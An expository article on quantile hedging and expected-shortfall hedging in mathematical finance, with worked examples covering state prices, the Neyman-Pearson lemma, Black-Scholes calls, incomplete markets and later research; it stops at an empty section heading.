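# Quantile hedging: maximising the probability of reaching a target

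## Targets, shortfalls and three ways to rank gambles

Quantile hedging is a method from mathematical finance for someone who will owe an uncertain sum at a future date and cannot afford to guarantee payment. For a given budget, it finds the trading strategy most likely to cover the debt in full. Hans Föllmer and Peter Leukert, two mathematicians at Humboldt University in Berlin, worked out the general theory in *Quantile hedging* (1999).

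The problem behind quantile hedging also arises outside finance. A student needs 50 marks to pass an examination, and a shop needs enough in its account on Friday to pay wages. An agent with such a target can aim for the highest average result, the best chance of reaching the target, or the smallest average shortfall. These aims can lead to three different choices from the same set of gambles.

Föllmer and Leukert acknowledged a weakness in maximising the probability of success, which is that it ignores the size of a failure, so a near miss counts the same as a disaster. An agent with this aim may therefore behave recklessly. To find out, we need to know what each aim makes an agent do, and whether giving every failure zero credit causes any recklessness or something else does, such as the choice of target or how much the agent is free to lose.

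### The quantities

Let V be an agent's final result and H the target, so the agent succeeds if V is at least H. The target can be a fixed number, such as 100, or vary with the state of the world, as it does for an insurer who owes more after a storm than after a calm year. P stands for probability, and E for the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

The success probability is P(V ≥ H). The shortfall is (H − V)+, where the plus sign means that negative values are replaced with zero. With a target of 100, a result of 70 leaves a shortfall of 30, and a result of 130 leaves none. The expected shortfall, E[(H − V)+], is the average shortfall over all outcomes, counting successes as zero. The expected result is E[V].

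The shortfall always equals H minus the smaller of V and H. For a fixed target, minimising the expected shortfall is therefore the same as maximising the expected result after capping it at H. Each extra unit of money raises the capped result by one unit until it reaches H, and any further money adds nothing.

A loss function l describes how bad a shortfall of each size is. The hedger then minimises E[l((H − V)+)], which *Efficient hedging* (Föllmer and Leukert, 2000) calls the shortfall risk. In the paper's main setting, l(0) = 0 and l is increasing and convex. Convexity means that each extra unit of shortfall adds at least as much loss as the one before, and it corresponds to aversion to risk. With l(x) = x, the shortfall risk is the expected shortfall, while with l(x) = x², a shortfall of 20 is four times as bad as a shortfall of 10.

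Success probability fits the same formula if l is a step function, equal to zero when there is no shortfall and to one for any shortfall, however small. The average of l is then the probability of failure. This function is not convex, because the first penny of shortfall does all the harm and the rest adds none. This is why the criterion is criticised for treating a near miss as badly as a large shortfall.

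### Three gambles with a target of 100

Suppose the target is 100 and the agent must choose one of three gambles. A pays 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B pays 90 for certain. C pays 300 with probability 0.35 and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Expected result | Success probability | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 105 | 0.35 | 65 |

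An agent who maximises the expected result chooses C, one who maximises the probability of success chooses A, and one who minimises expected shortfall chooses B. B always misses the target by 10, while A misses by the full 100 in 40% of cases and C does so in 65%.

A majority vote among the three criteria produces a cycle, so it cannot pick a best gamble. C beats B on expected result and success probability, B beats A on expected result and expected shortfall, and A beats C on success probability and expected shortfall. To choose, the agent has to decide how bad a failure is.

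C's expected result is high because of the 200 units it pays above the target, which are worthless under the other two criteria. If C were capped at 100, its expected result would drop to 35. B has the lowest success probability because 90 misses the target, and this criterion treats any miss the same as ending with nothing. Turning down a sure 90 for a 40% risk of ending with nothing looks foolish if the 100 is a savings goal, but A is the sensible choice if 100 is the price of the only ticket home, because 90 would not buy it.

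Success probability is also very sensitive to the target. Lowering the target to 90 raises B from last place to first, with a success probability of 1. The expected shortfalls change only a little, to 36 for A, zero for B and 58.5 for C, and their order stays the same. The expected result does not depend on the target.

### The other "expected shortfall"

In banking, "expected shortfall" has a different meaning. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, in force since January 2023, defines it as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk, which is the loss that a bank should exceed only with a small, preset probability. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) describe it as the average loss in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x, and acknowledge that other writers had already used the term in another sense. They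 show that it is the same as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the less confusing name.

CVaR averages over a fixed share of the worst outcomes and involves no target, whereas expected shortfall in the hedging sense, E[(H − V)+], averages the shortfall from the target over every outcome. In the worst 40% of cases, A and C both pay nothing and B pays 90, so A and C have the same CVaR at that level. However, their expected shortfalls in the hedging sense are 40 and 65, respectively.

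The two quantities also have different mathematical properties. Schulmerich and Trautmann (2003), in *Local Expected Shortfall-Hedging in Discrete Time*, say that expected shortfall satisfies only three of the four axioms for a "coherent" risk measure, but they defend it as reasonable for hedging. Acerbi and Tasche prove that their version satisfies all four. The hedging version fails the axiom that a sure gain of 10 must lower the risk of a gamble by exactly 10. Adding 10 to every outcome of A lowers its expected shortfall only from 40 to 36, because the extra money reduces the shortfall only in the 40% of cases where A misses the target.

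### Claims, hedges and state prices

In hedging, the target is a claim, a payment due on a future date whose size depends on what has happened by then. The seller of a call option, for example, owes the buyer the amount by which a share's price exceeds an agreed level, and otherwise owes nothing. Föllmer and Leukert note that older work on risk measured results against a fixed target return, whereas their investor aims at a random target. A hedge is a set of holdings that gains value when the debt grows, and a perfect hedge covers the claim whatever happens.

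In *Time-state Claims*, the economist William Sharpe explains how such payments are priced, using an imaginary economy whose only commodity is apples. Next year's weather will be either good or bad, and dealers trade promises to deliver apples in one case or the other. A promise of one apple costs 0.285 apples today if it pays only in good weather, and 0.665 if it pays only in bad weather. These are state prices, the cost today of one unit paid only if a given state occurs.

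State prices are enough to value anything that depends on the weather. In the companion text, *Valuation*, a tree that will bear 63 apples in good weather and 48 in bad is worth 63 × 0.285 + 48 × 0.665 = 49.875 apples today. If the tree sold for less, a trader could buy it, sell its future crop through the dealers and keep the difference without risk.

Real markets seldom offer such pure promises, but combinations of ordinary securities can produce the same payoffs. Sharpe's economy also has a bond, which costs 19 apples and pays 20 in either weather, and a share, which costs 30.875 and pays 43 in good weather and 28 in bad. Suppose a client asks a banker to guarantee 100 apples if the weather is good and 130 if it is bad. The banker buys 9.3 bonds and sells two shares short: she borrows the shares, sells them and owes the lender whatever they pay. The bonds pay her 186 apples in either weather.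 She owes the lender 86 in good weather and 56 in bad, which leaves the 100 or 130 she promised the client. The hedge costs 114.95 apples, and anything she charges above that is riskless profit.

This works because the economy has as many securities as states, and the securities pay in different proportions. A market is complete when traders can buy or build every state-dependent payoff at a single price. If drought were added as a third kind of weather without a third security, the market would become incomplete. Traders could not reproduce some claims with any mixture of bonds and shares, and ruling out riskless profit would narrow the price of those claims only to a range.

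An investor may not want to pay for a perfect hedge even where one exists. Föllmer and Leukert observe that capital is limited and that investors want to spread it over many business opportunities. A perfect hedge also removes the chance of a profit along with the risk of a loss.

### Real-world probabilities and pricing probabilities

The two state prices add up to 0.95, which is the price today of one apple next year whatever the weather. Dividing each state price by that sum gives 0.3 for good weather and 0.7 for bad. These numbers are positive and add up to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, usually written P*. The price of any payoff is its average under P*, multiplied by 0.95. For the tree, 0.3 × 63 + 0.7 × 48 is 52.5, and 0.95 times that is 49.875 again. Mathematicians call P* an equivalent martingale measure, and a complete market has only one.

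The real-world probabilities, P, describe how likely each kind of weather is. P* also depends on how badly people want an apple in each kind of weather, so it is not a forecast. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, a 2015 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scarcity. A household may pay a lot for insurance against a flood or the loss of a job, even if it thinks the event highly unlikely, because resources would be scarce if it happened. The flood then has a higher probability under P* than under P. Critics object that market-based probabilities forecast badly. Feldman and colleagues reply that a policymaker needs to know how much people value resources in each possible future, which statistical forecasts leave out.

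A hedger needs P* to work out the cost of meeting the target in a given state, and P to work out how much that state adds to the chance of success. The hedger can infer P* from prices, at least where trading is active, but P has to come from a statistical model or somebody's judgement. Any error in P directly affects the estimated probability of success.

To compare the two, suppose a debtor owes the banker's claim, 100 apples in good weather and 130 in bad. He has only 100 apples to spend today, 14.95 fewer than the perfect hedge requires. Suppose also that the real-world probability of good weather is 0.4 and that he must end with at least zero apples in either case. His best purchase depends on his aim.

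| Aim | Apples held if good (owes 100) | Apples held if bad (owes 130) | Success probability | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected result | 350.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 78.0 |
| Highest success probability | 47.5 | 130 | 0.6 | 21.0 |
| Lowest expected shortfall | 100 | 107.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 |

Good-weather apples are cheap relative to the real probability of good weather. One apple spent on them today returns 1.40 apples on average, against 0.90 for bad-weather apples. A debtor who wants the highest expected result therefore spends everything on good-weather apples. One who wants the lowest expected shortfall also buys good-weather apples first, but stops at 100 because any more would be surplus, and spends the rest on bad-weather apples. A debtor who wants the best chance of meeting the target can afford to cover either kind of weather but not both, so he covers bad weather,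 which is likelier. Bad weather is then his success set, the set of states in which his strategy meets the target.

Covering it costs him 86.45 apples and leaves 13.55. In the table he spends the remainder on 47.5 good-weather apples, but his success probability would still be 0.6 if he threw the remainder away. His creditor would then be worse off in good weather, with a shortfall of 100 apples instead of 52.5.

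Two zeros apply to the debtor, and they are easy to confuse. Failure scores zero, however much he has left to hand over, and his holdings may not fall below zero, a limit known as a floor. Föllmer and Leukert impose the same floor when they require that the value of a strategy never be negative. Bouchard (2010), in *Portfolio management under risk contraints*, sets a lower bound on starting capital in his version of the problem "in order to avoid degenerate results". Because every failure scores zero, the debtor has no reason to save anything from one. The floor limits how much he can lose. If he does something alarming, the cause may be the score, a floor that is too low, or a target that never matched what his creditor cared about.

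## Quantile hedging: the best chance of success for a limited budget

The debtor in the last example only had to choose in which of two kinds of weather to pay. A bank that has sold a call option faces a share price that could end at any level, and it can change its holdings at any moment until the option expires. Quantile hedging reduces the bank's problem to the debtor's problem of choosing the states in which to pay.

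The method grew out of a gambling problem. Martin Kulldorff, a statistician, had studied how to play a favourable game to reach a given level of wealth before time runs out. A talk by David Heath on those results prompted Föllmer to propose quantile hedging at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge in March 1995. Föllmer and Leukert present their solution as a translation of Kulldorff's method to a general setting. They submitted the paper in January 1998, and the journal *Finance and Stochastics* published it in 1999.

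### From trading strategies to sets of states

The hedger owes a claim H at time T. We assume a zero interest rate to keep the formulas short, so the price of any payoff is its average, written E*, under the pricing probabilities P*. A perfect hedge costs H₀ = E*[H]. The hedger has only V₀, which is less than H₀, and wants the trading strategy with the highest probability of covering the claim, P(V_T ≥ H), where V_T is the final value of the holdings. The value of the holdings may not fall below zero at any time up to T.

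We can ignore most differences between trading strategies when searching for the best one. Every strategy ends with at least H in its success set A and, because of the floor, at least zero elsewhere. Its final value is therefore never less than a simpler payoff that equals H in A and zero elsewhere. Since a payoff cannot cost less than a smaller one, the strategy must cost at least as much as this simpler payoff, which costs E*[H·1_A], where 1_A equals one in A and zero outside it.

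In a complete market the hedger can buy the simpler payoff for exactly that price. Nothing is lost, then, by looking only at payoffs of this kind, which traders call knockout options. The problem becomes:

maximise P(A), subject to E*[H·1_A] ≤ V₀.

This step depends on the floor of zero on the hedger's final wealth. Without it, the hedger could pay for success in A by taking on debts outside A, and the lower bound on the cost would no longer hold.

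### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Dividing the budget constraint by H₀ turns the hedging problem into a familiar one from statistics. Each state accounts for a share of the cost of the perfect hedge. The shares are never negative and add up to one, so they can serve as a third set of probabilities, Q*. If a state accounts for a fifth of the full cost, its probability under Q* is 0.2. The budget constraint becomes Q*(A) ≤ α, where α = V₀/H₀ is the fraction of the full cost that the hedger can afford.

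Statisticians face the same problem when they test a hypothesis Q against an alternative P. They must choose in advance the set A of observations that would lead them to reject Q. They want to maximise P(A), the probability of rejecting Q when P is true, while keeping Q(A), the probability of rejecting Q when Q is true, no higher than some small α. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma in 1933 that gives the best choice of A, which is to take the observations that are most probable under P relative to Q, in order, until Q(A) reaches α.

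The proof is an exchange argument. Let Ã contain every observation for which the ratio dP/dQ is greater than some cutoff k, with k chosen so that Q(Ã) = α. Let A be any other set with Q(A) ≤ α. Turning Ã into A means removing observations with a ratio above k and adding observations with a ratio of k or less. The added observations cannot have more total Q-probability than the removed ones, because Q(Ã) already equals α. The exchange therefore cannot increase the set's P-probability.

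The hedger is not testing anything, but the mathematics is the same with Q* in place of Q. Since the probability of a state under Q* is its probability under P* multiplied by H/H₀, the best success set is

Ã = {dP/dP* > ã·H},

where dP/dP* is the ratio of a state's real-world probability to its pricing probability, and the constant ã is set so that covering Ã uses up the budget. The hedger then replicates the claim on Ã and lets everything else go.

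Covering a state costs its pricing probability times the claim, and adds the state's real probability to the chance of success. The formula ranks states by the real probability they add per unit of cost, and the hedger covers them in that order until the money runs out. States in which nothing is owed cost nothing to cover. The hedger gives up states whose pricing probability is high relative to their real probability, and states in which the claim is large.

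### A market with four states

Consider a market with four equally likely states. The state prices add up to one, so they are also the pricing probabilities.

| State | Real probability | State price | Claim | Cost of covering | Probability per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.025 |

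A perfect hedge costs 30. With a budget of 10, the hedger covers states 1 and 2 and succeeds with probability 0.5. Covering state 3 or state 4 instead would also cost 10 but succeed with probability only 0.25.

The general formula gives the same answer with ã = 0.025. In state 1, dP/dP* is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, which exceeds 0.025 × 10 = 0.25. In state 2 it is 0.833, which exceeds 0.5. The two sides are equal in state 3 (1.25) and state 4 (2.5), so neither state qualifies.

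The hedger ends with 10, 20, 0 and 0 in the four states. The expected shortfall is (50 + 100)/4 = 37.5, and the worst shortfall is 100. A unit of money is cheapest in state 4, where it costs a quarter of its price in state 1, but the hedger leaves state 4 uncovered because the debt there is ten times as large as in state 1.

A budget of 20 would raise the success probability to 0.75, since the hedger could cover one of the two remaining states. Covering state 3 leaves 100 unpaid in state 4, while covering state 4 leaves only 50 unpaid in state 3. Either choice costs 10 and adds 0.25 to the success probability, so the hedger has no reason to prefer the smaller default.

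### When the budget does not fit: the success ratio

The solution above requires a set of states that costs exactly the budget. When prices vary continuously, the hedger can usually find one by moving the cutoff slightly. When states can only be bought in large blocks, buying them in order of value for money may not maximise the probability of success.

Choosing the best value first fails for the debtor of the last section, who could afford to cover either kind of weather but not both. Covering good weather adds 0.014 to his chance of success per apple, against 0.007 for bad weather. But if he covers good weather first, he can't afford to cover bad weather, and his chance of success is 0.4 instead of the 0.6 he would get by covering bad weather alone. The same problem arises in packing a suitcase, where choosing items by value for weight may leave unused space.

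Föllmer and Leukert deal with such cases by changing the objective. The success ratio of a strategy is 1 if it meets the claim, and otherwise V_T/H, the fraction of the claim it pays. The hedger maximises the average of this ratio under P. The statistical counterpart is a randomised test, in which the statistician rejects the hypothesis with some probability between zero and one when an observation falls on the borderline. That probability corresponds to the fraction of the claim the hedger pays in a borderline state.

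Under this objective, the debtor does best to buy in order. This is the same purchase that minimised his expected shortfall, and it gives an expected success ratio of 0.90, compared with 0.79 if he covered bad weather first. In the four-state market, a hedger with a budget of 15 can cover states 1 and 2 in full and pay a quarter of the claim in each of states 3 and 4. This gives an expected success ratio of 0.625, although the success probability is still 0.5.

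The success ratio gives partial credit when the payment falls short, so paying 90 on a debt of 100 scores 0.9. Within any state, each extra unit of payment adds the same amount to the ratio until the debt is fully paid. The hedger therefore starts with the state that adds the most expected success ratio per unit of budget, and fills it before moving to the next. With a budget of 10 in the four-state market, the highest expected success ratio still comes from covering states 1 and 2 and leaving nothing in states 3 and 4. In this example, a score that rises in proportion to the payment produces the same all-or-nothing payoff as one that counts every failure as zero.

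### The least cost of a given chance

The hedger can also fix the probability of success and find the least capital needed to achieve it. If a failure probability of ε is acceptable, the same lemma shows that the best plan is to abandon the states that cost most to hedge per unit of probability, until their total probability reaches ε. *Quantile hedging for basket derivatives* (2010) treats both problems for options on several shares at once.

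In the four-state market, success probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 cost at least 4, 10, 20 and 30, respectively. Each additional 0.25 of probability costs at least as much as the previous one because the hedger buys the cheapest increments first.

A single formula covers the general case in a complete market. Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido (2026), in *Error analysis for the numerical approximation of the quantile hedging problem*, state it as follows. Let Z = dP*/dP, so that Z·H is the cost of covering a state per unit of its real probability, and let q be the p-quantile of Z·H. The least cost of success with probability p is

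E[Z·H·1{Z·H < q}] + q·(p − P(Z·H < q)).

The first term is the cost of all states where Z·H is below the cutoff q. The second is the cost of the remaining probability, at a price of q per unit. In the four-state market, Z·H is 16, 24, 40 and 40. For p = 0.6 the cutoff is 40, and the cost is 10 + 40 × 0.1 = 14. No combination of whole states has probability 0.6, so the formula gives the price of an expected success ratio of 0.6.

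Föllmer and Leukert compare this version with value at risk, since both start from a chosen level of safety such as 99%. A hedger who can trade until the deadline needs less capital to reach that level than one who must fix a position at the start.

### A call option over ten years

Föllmer and Leukert use the Black-Scholes model, the standard model of option pricing, to show how much capital a hedger can save by accepting a small risk of failure. In this model, a share price fluctuates continuously around a trend, with constant drift m and constant volatility σ. The claim is a call option, which pays if the final share price X_T is above the agreed strike price K.

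In this model dP/dP* is proportional to X_T raised to the power m/σ². If m is no greater than σ², the claim grows fast enough that covering higher prices is always worse value than covering lower ones, so the hedger pays the claim in full up to a cutoff price and pays nothing above it. If m is greater than σ², very high prices are likely enough to be worth covering again, so the hedger fails only in a middle band of prices.

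Their numerical example has T = 10, σ = 1, m = 0.5, K = 0.5 and an initial share price of 1. The capital figures below are theirs, and the other two columns follow from their formulas.

| Accepted probability of failure | Capital as a fraction of the full cost | Cutoff price | Average unpaid claim when the hedge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 1,566 | 11,850 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 182 | 2,780 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 58 | 1,440 |

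A perfect hedge costs 0.92, and a hedger who accepts a 1% chance of failure saves 0.23, a quarter of the cost. The hedge fails when the share has risen more than 1,566-fold, and the unpaid debt then averages nearly 13,000 times the cost of the perfect hedge. These cases account for about 80% of the option's average payout but only a quarter of the cost of the perfect hedge, because market prices imply a probability of about one in 20,000 for such a rise, while its real probability is one in 100.

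In this example, a target of 99% success is far less safe for the creditor than it sounds. The expected shortfall is 118 at the 1% level and rises only to 144 at the 10% level, because most of the average loss lies in the first 1% the hedger gives up.

The example is also extreme, because if time is in years, a volatility of 1 means annual swings of about 100% for a decade. For a one-year call with the initial price and strike both at 100, a volatility of 20% and a drift of 4%, Föllmer and Leukert's formulas give 0.95, 0.78 and 0.61 of the full cost for failure probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. At the 1% level, the hedger saves about 0.42 out of 7.97, and the average unpaid claim is 74. That is still large compared with the saving, but no longer thousands of times larger than the cost of the whole hedge.

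Föllmer and Leukert prove that the maximum success probability in this model always rises with capital at a decreasing rate. In the ten-year example, a hedger with no money succeeds 41% of the time, because the option often expires worthless. A third of the full cost raises this to 90%, and the remaining two thirds add the last 10 percentage points.

Carrying out the strategy is harder than pricing it. At the 1% level, the hedger delivers more than 1,565 if the final price is just below the cutoff and nothing if it is just above. If the share trades near the cutoff shortly before the deadline, a tiny price movement determines which of these the hedger must deliver. Bouchard warns that hedging payoffs with such jumps can require very large positions that change rapidly. Föllmer and Leukert concede that knockout options are inconvenient to hedge in practice, but leave that problem to others.

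### Incomplete markets and superhedging

In an incomplete market, a perfect hedge may not exist. The safe course is superhedging, which means holding a portfolio whose final value is at least the claim's payoff in every state, and sometimes more. Many pricing measures P* are consistent with the prices of traded securities in such a market, and the cost of superhedging is the highest price of the claim under any of them.

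Suppose a share costs 100 today and will end at 120, 100 or 80, with a zero interest rate. A call with a strike of 100 pays 20 if the share ends at 120 and nothing otherwise. A hedger who has sold the call can borrow 40 and add 10 of its own money to buy half a share. After repaying the loan, it has 20, 10 or 0. This covers the call in every case, but leaves 10 more than needed if the share ends at 100. No mixture of the share and a loan can cover the call in every case without leaving a surplus in the middle one. Any price for the call between 0 and 10 is free of arbitrage.

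In many realistic models the waste is much greater. If a share's volatility is uncertain, superhedging a call can cost as much as the share, so the hedger might as well buy and hold the share. A method that saves capital is especially useful in these models.

Föllmer and Leukert's solution has the same form as before. The hedger chooses what fraction φ of the claim to pay in each state to maximise the expected success ratio, then superhedges the reduced claim φ·H. The budget must cover the reduced claim under every possible P*, so the problem corresponds to testing a family of hypotheses against one alternative. With a budget of 5 in the example above, the hedger can buy a quarter of a share and deliver half the claim when the price reaches 120. If the three prices are equally likely, the expected success ratio is 0.83.

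They also solve a model in which volatility jumps to a random new level at a known date. Until that date, the hedger divides its capital among the possible share prices so that one more unit of capital would add the same success probability at each price. Once the new volatility is known, the market is complete again and the hedger follows the ordinary quantile strategy with the capital it then has.

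Quantile hedging gives sellers a way to set a price in an incomplete market, where they must choose from a range of arbitrage-free prices. Choosing directly among pricing probabilities is abstract, so Föllmer and Leukert suggest that the seller choose an acceptable probability of failure instead. The capital needed for that probability typically lies inside the range.

### Later extensions

The original theory assumes that the hedger knows P and can trade for free. Barski (2018), in *Quantile hedging on markets with proportional transaction costs*, drops the assumption of free trading. When converting between assets costs a fraction of the amount converted, the hedger cannot use one asset at full value to cover a debt in another. Barski therefore defines the success ratio as the largest fraction of the claim, the same for every asset, that the hedger can deliver after paying to convert its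 holdings.

Bayraktar and Wang (2014), in *Quantile hedging in a semi-static market with model uncertainty*, drop the second assumption. Their hedger has a set of possible models for share prices and wants to guarantee an expected success ratio under the worst of them. Guaranteeing a success probability can be very expensive in this setting. Suppose that for every possible price path, some model in the set makes that path certain. A strategy that fails on even one path then has zero probability of success under one of the models, so any guarantee above zero requires a full superhedge. The success ratio avoids this because it counts partial payment on a failed path. For example, delivering half the claim on every path guarantees a ratio of one half at half the cost of a full superhedge.

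Other work also limits how badly the hedge may fail. *On the shortfall risk control* (2014) caps the shortfall. Bénézet, Chassagneux and Yang (2023), in *An optimal transport approach for the multiple quantile hedging problem*, allow several probability targets at once. For example, a seller could ask to cover the claim with probability 0.9 and to come within 10 units of it with probability 0.99. They show that finding the cheapest such hedge amounts to an optimal transport problem, in which one distribution is moved onto another at the lowest cost. They suggest that sellers may find it easier to list such targets than to write down a utility function.

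*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) studies a version of the goal problem that started the subject, in which the goal moves with economic conditions and the investor does not control the deadline. The best policy can put less money into a share when its expected return rises, unlike the usual advice for an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth.

Most models have no explicit solution, so a hedger needs numerical methods. Modern ones track the current probability of success alongside the share price. The strategy determines how strongly this probability responds to market movements, and the probability must reach zero or one by the deadline. *A numerical scheme for the quantile hedging problem* (2019) took this approach with a grid of prices and probabilities. Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido have since proved a bound on the error when the hedger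 can change the probability's response only at fixed intervals. The bound shrinks roughly as the eighth root of the interval, so halving the bound takes about 256 times as many steps.

They also trained neural networks to choose the response. In the first version, a large step could push the calculated probability above one or below zero, and moving it back to the nearest limit introduced an error. Training favoured large steps that made the hedge look cheaper than it was. In a test problem with a true cost of 0.8, the network's estimate was 0.693. Limiting the size of steps when the probability was near zero or one brought the estimate to 0.7998.

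The results were less accurate for an actual option. Bénézet and colleagues used a one-year put, which pays the amount by which the final price falls below the strike. The initial price and the strike were both 100, the volatility was 20% and the drift was 10%. The put expires worthless 65.5% of the time, so a success probability of 0.655 costs nothing. The explicit formula gives a cost of about 0.74 for a success probability of 0.8, compared with 7.97 for a perfect hedge. The improved network's estimate was off by 0.27, more than a third of the true cost. For a probability of 0.7, the true cost is only about 0.06, and the average error was still 0.14 with 100 time steps.

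## Minimising expected shortfall, and the scale of loss functions

Quantile hedging can leave very large debts unpaid, as the ten-year call showed. In *Efficient hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert instead choose the strategy that minimises the shortfall risk, E[l((H − V_T)+)], for a given budget and with the same floor of zero.

As before, the hedger only has to choose what fraction φ of the claim H to pay in each state, which leaves a shortfall of (1 − φ)H. Under the pass/fail score, the hedger could consider only fractions of zero and one, but under another loss function the best fraction may lie between them.

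### The linear case

With l(x) = x, the hedger minimises the expected shortfall, E[(1 − φ)H]. Since E[H] does not depend on the strategy, this is the same as maximising E[φH], the average amount paid, subject to E*[φH] ≤ V₀.

Suppose the hedger pays one more unit in a state where it has not yet covered the debt. The unit costs the state's pricing probability and lowers the expected shortfall by the state's real probability. Its value for money is therefore dP/dP*, and the hedger pays in full wherever

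dP/dP* > ã,

with ã set to use up the budget and partial payment in borderline states, as before.

The quantile hedging condition, dP/dP* > ã·H, is harder to satisfy in states where the hedger owes more. The condition here does not contain H, because each unit of debt covered reduces the shortfall, and a larger debt only means more units to buy at the same rate. If the hedger owed the same amount in every state, H would be constant and the two conditions would select the same states.

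In the four-state market, a unit of budget spent in states 1 to 4 lowers the expected shortfall by 0.625, 0.833, 1.25 and 2.5, respectively. The linear hedger therefore covers state 4 first, then 3, 2 and 1, while the quantile hedger starts with state 1 and then covers state 2. With a budget of 10, the linear hedger pays 100 in state 4 and nothing in the other three. Its success probability is 0.25, half that of the quantile hedge, but its expected shortfall is 20, compared with 37.5 for the quantile hedge. Each further 10 units of budget help less than the 10 before, since the first 10 lower the expected shortfall from 45 to 20, the next 10 to 7.5, and the last 10 to zero.

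The payoff is still all-or-nothing, as under the success ratio, because each unit paid in a given state reduces the expected shortfall by the same amount. In *Methods of Partial Hedging*, Cvitanić (1999) surveyed both problems and reported that the best strategy for each is a binary option on the claim, which pays the claim in full or not at all. For expected loss in incomplete markets, Cvitanić (2000) also obtained a knock-out option. The solution of a second optimisation problem determines the states in which this option pays nothing.

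Schulmerich and Trautmann calculate the hedge for markets with fixed trading dates, including incomplete markets, by solving a series of linear programs. The number of programs grows exponentially with the number of dates. If they minimise the expected shortfall over only the next trading period, the number of programs grows in proportion to the number of dates, and the results stay close to the true optimum in their numerical example.

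They also argue for the linear loss itself. Suppose a bank has many independent trading desks, and each reports its expected shortfall to a supervisor, who sets aside the total as a reserve. Each desk's position plus its share of the reserve is worth at least zero on average, so by the law of large numbers the reserve will cover nearly all the bank's losses. A desk that fails completely does little harm, because only the sum matters to the bank. However, the argument depends on independence, so it would not apply to a bank whose desks had all sold calls on the same share.

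### A three-month call

Föllmer and Leukert work through a call option with a strike of 110 that expires in three months. The share price starts at 100, with a volatility of 30% and a drift of 8% a year. A perfect hedge costs 2.5 and the hedger has 1.

Their formulas give nearly opposite hedges for the two criteria. The quantile hedge pays the claim if the share ends at or below about 124, and pays nothing above that. The linear hedge pays nothing if the share ends between 110 and about 129.5, and pays the whole claim above that. The linear hedger starts by covering the high prices, which the quantile hedger gives up because the debt there is large.

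The quantile hedge succeeds with probability 0.91 and the linear hedge with probability 0.77, counting the 72% of cases in which the option expires worthless. Their expected shortfalls are close, at 1.97 and 1.78, but when the quantile hedge fails, its shortfall averages about 23 and has no upper limit, while the linear hedge's failures average under 8 and cannot exceed 19.5.

The linear hedger covers high prices because the drift is positive, which makes them more likely in reality than the market's pricing probabilities imply. If the drift were negative, covering low prices would be better value, and the hedger would give up the high ones. With no drift, P and P* coincide, and every strategy that spends the whole budget without overpaying has the same expected shortfall. The choice of states therefore depends on the estimated drift, and when the drift is close to zero, a small error in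 the estimate can reverse it.

Karatzas and Cvitanić (1999), in *On dynamic measures of risk*, allow for this uncertainty. They consider a family of models with different rates of growth for share prices. For each model they find the smallest expected shortfall the hedger can achieve with the available capital, and they measure the risk of the debt by the largest of these shortfalls. They also discuss a Bayesian version of the measure.

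### Losses that grow more slowly than the shortfall

Föllmer and Leukert connect the two criteria by varying the exponent p in the loss function l(x) = x^p. Setting p = 1 gives the linear case. As p falls to zero, the loss from any positive shortfall approaches 1, which is the pass/fail score.

The loss function is concave when p is between zero and one, so each extra unit of shortfall adds less loss than the one before. With p = 0.5, a single shortfall of 100 counts as 10, while two shortfalls of 50 count as about 14. The hedger is therefore risk-seeking and, when states are equally likely, would rather have a large shortfall in one state than moderate shortfalls in two.

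Partial payment is poor value under a concave loss. Paying a fraction φ of a debt removes at most the fraction φ of the loss, since l((1 − φ)H) is at least (1 − φ)·l(H). If the hedger pays either everything or nothing, the two sides are equal. Föllmer and Leukert use this to show that the best payoff is all-or-nothing. The hedger ranks states by the loss that full payment would remove per unit of cost, which gives the success set

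dP/dP* > a·H^(1 − p),

again assuming that some set of whole states uses up the budget. At p = 0 the right-hand side contains H in full, as in quantile hedging, and at p = 1 the claim disappears from it. Between these values the exponent only changes how strongly a large debt counts against a state.

In the four-state market with a budget of 10, comparing every affordable combination shows that the best hedge covers states 1 and 2 when p is below about 0.36, and state 4 when p is between that value and 1. For the three-month call, the best hedge changes more gradually. It is exactly the quantile hedge for p up to about 0.11. For larger p, the hedger also covers very high prices and fails only in a middle band, whose lower edge falls to the strike price as p rises towards 1.

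Favero and Vargiolu (2007), in *Shortfall risk minimising strategies in the binomial model*, studied a market in which a share price rises or falls by a fixed factor in each period. They found, to their surprise, that an investor with a linear loss behaves exactly like a risk-seeking one. Their model sets no limit on the hedger's debt. The best hedges then cover the claim on every price path except one, where the entire shortfall occurs.

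For example, suppose there are ten periods, the real probability of a rise is 0.45, the pricing probability is 0.4, and the hedger has 1 unit less than the cost of a perfect hedge. Favero and Vargiolu's formulas give the following results.

| Loss function | Path on which the hedge fails | Probability of failure | Shortfall on that path | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Ten rises | 0.0003 | 9,537 | 3.2 |
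| Linear | Ten falls | 0.0025 | 165 | 0.42 |

Minimising expected shortfall makes failure more likely than maximising the probability of success does, but the shortfall on failure is much smaller. Even so, a budget that is 1 too small still leads to a shortfall of 165 when the hedge fails. For losses of the form x^p, the probability-maximising hedge is optimal for exponents below about 0.49, and the hedge that minimises expected shortfall is optimal for exponents from there up to 1.

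### Losses that grow faster than the shortfall

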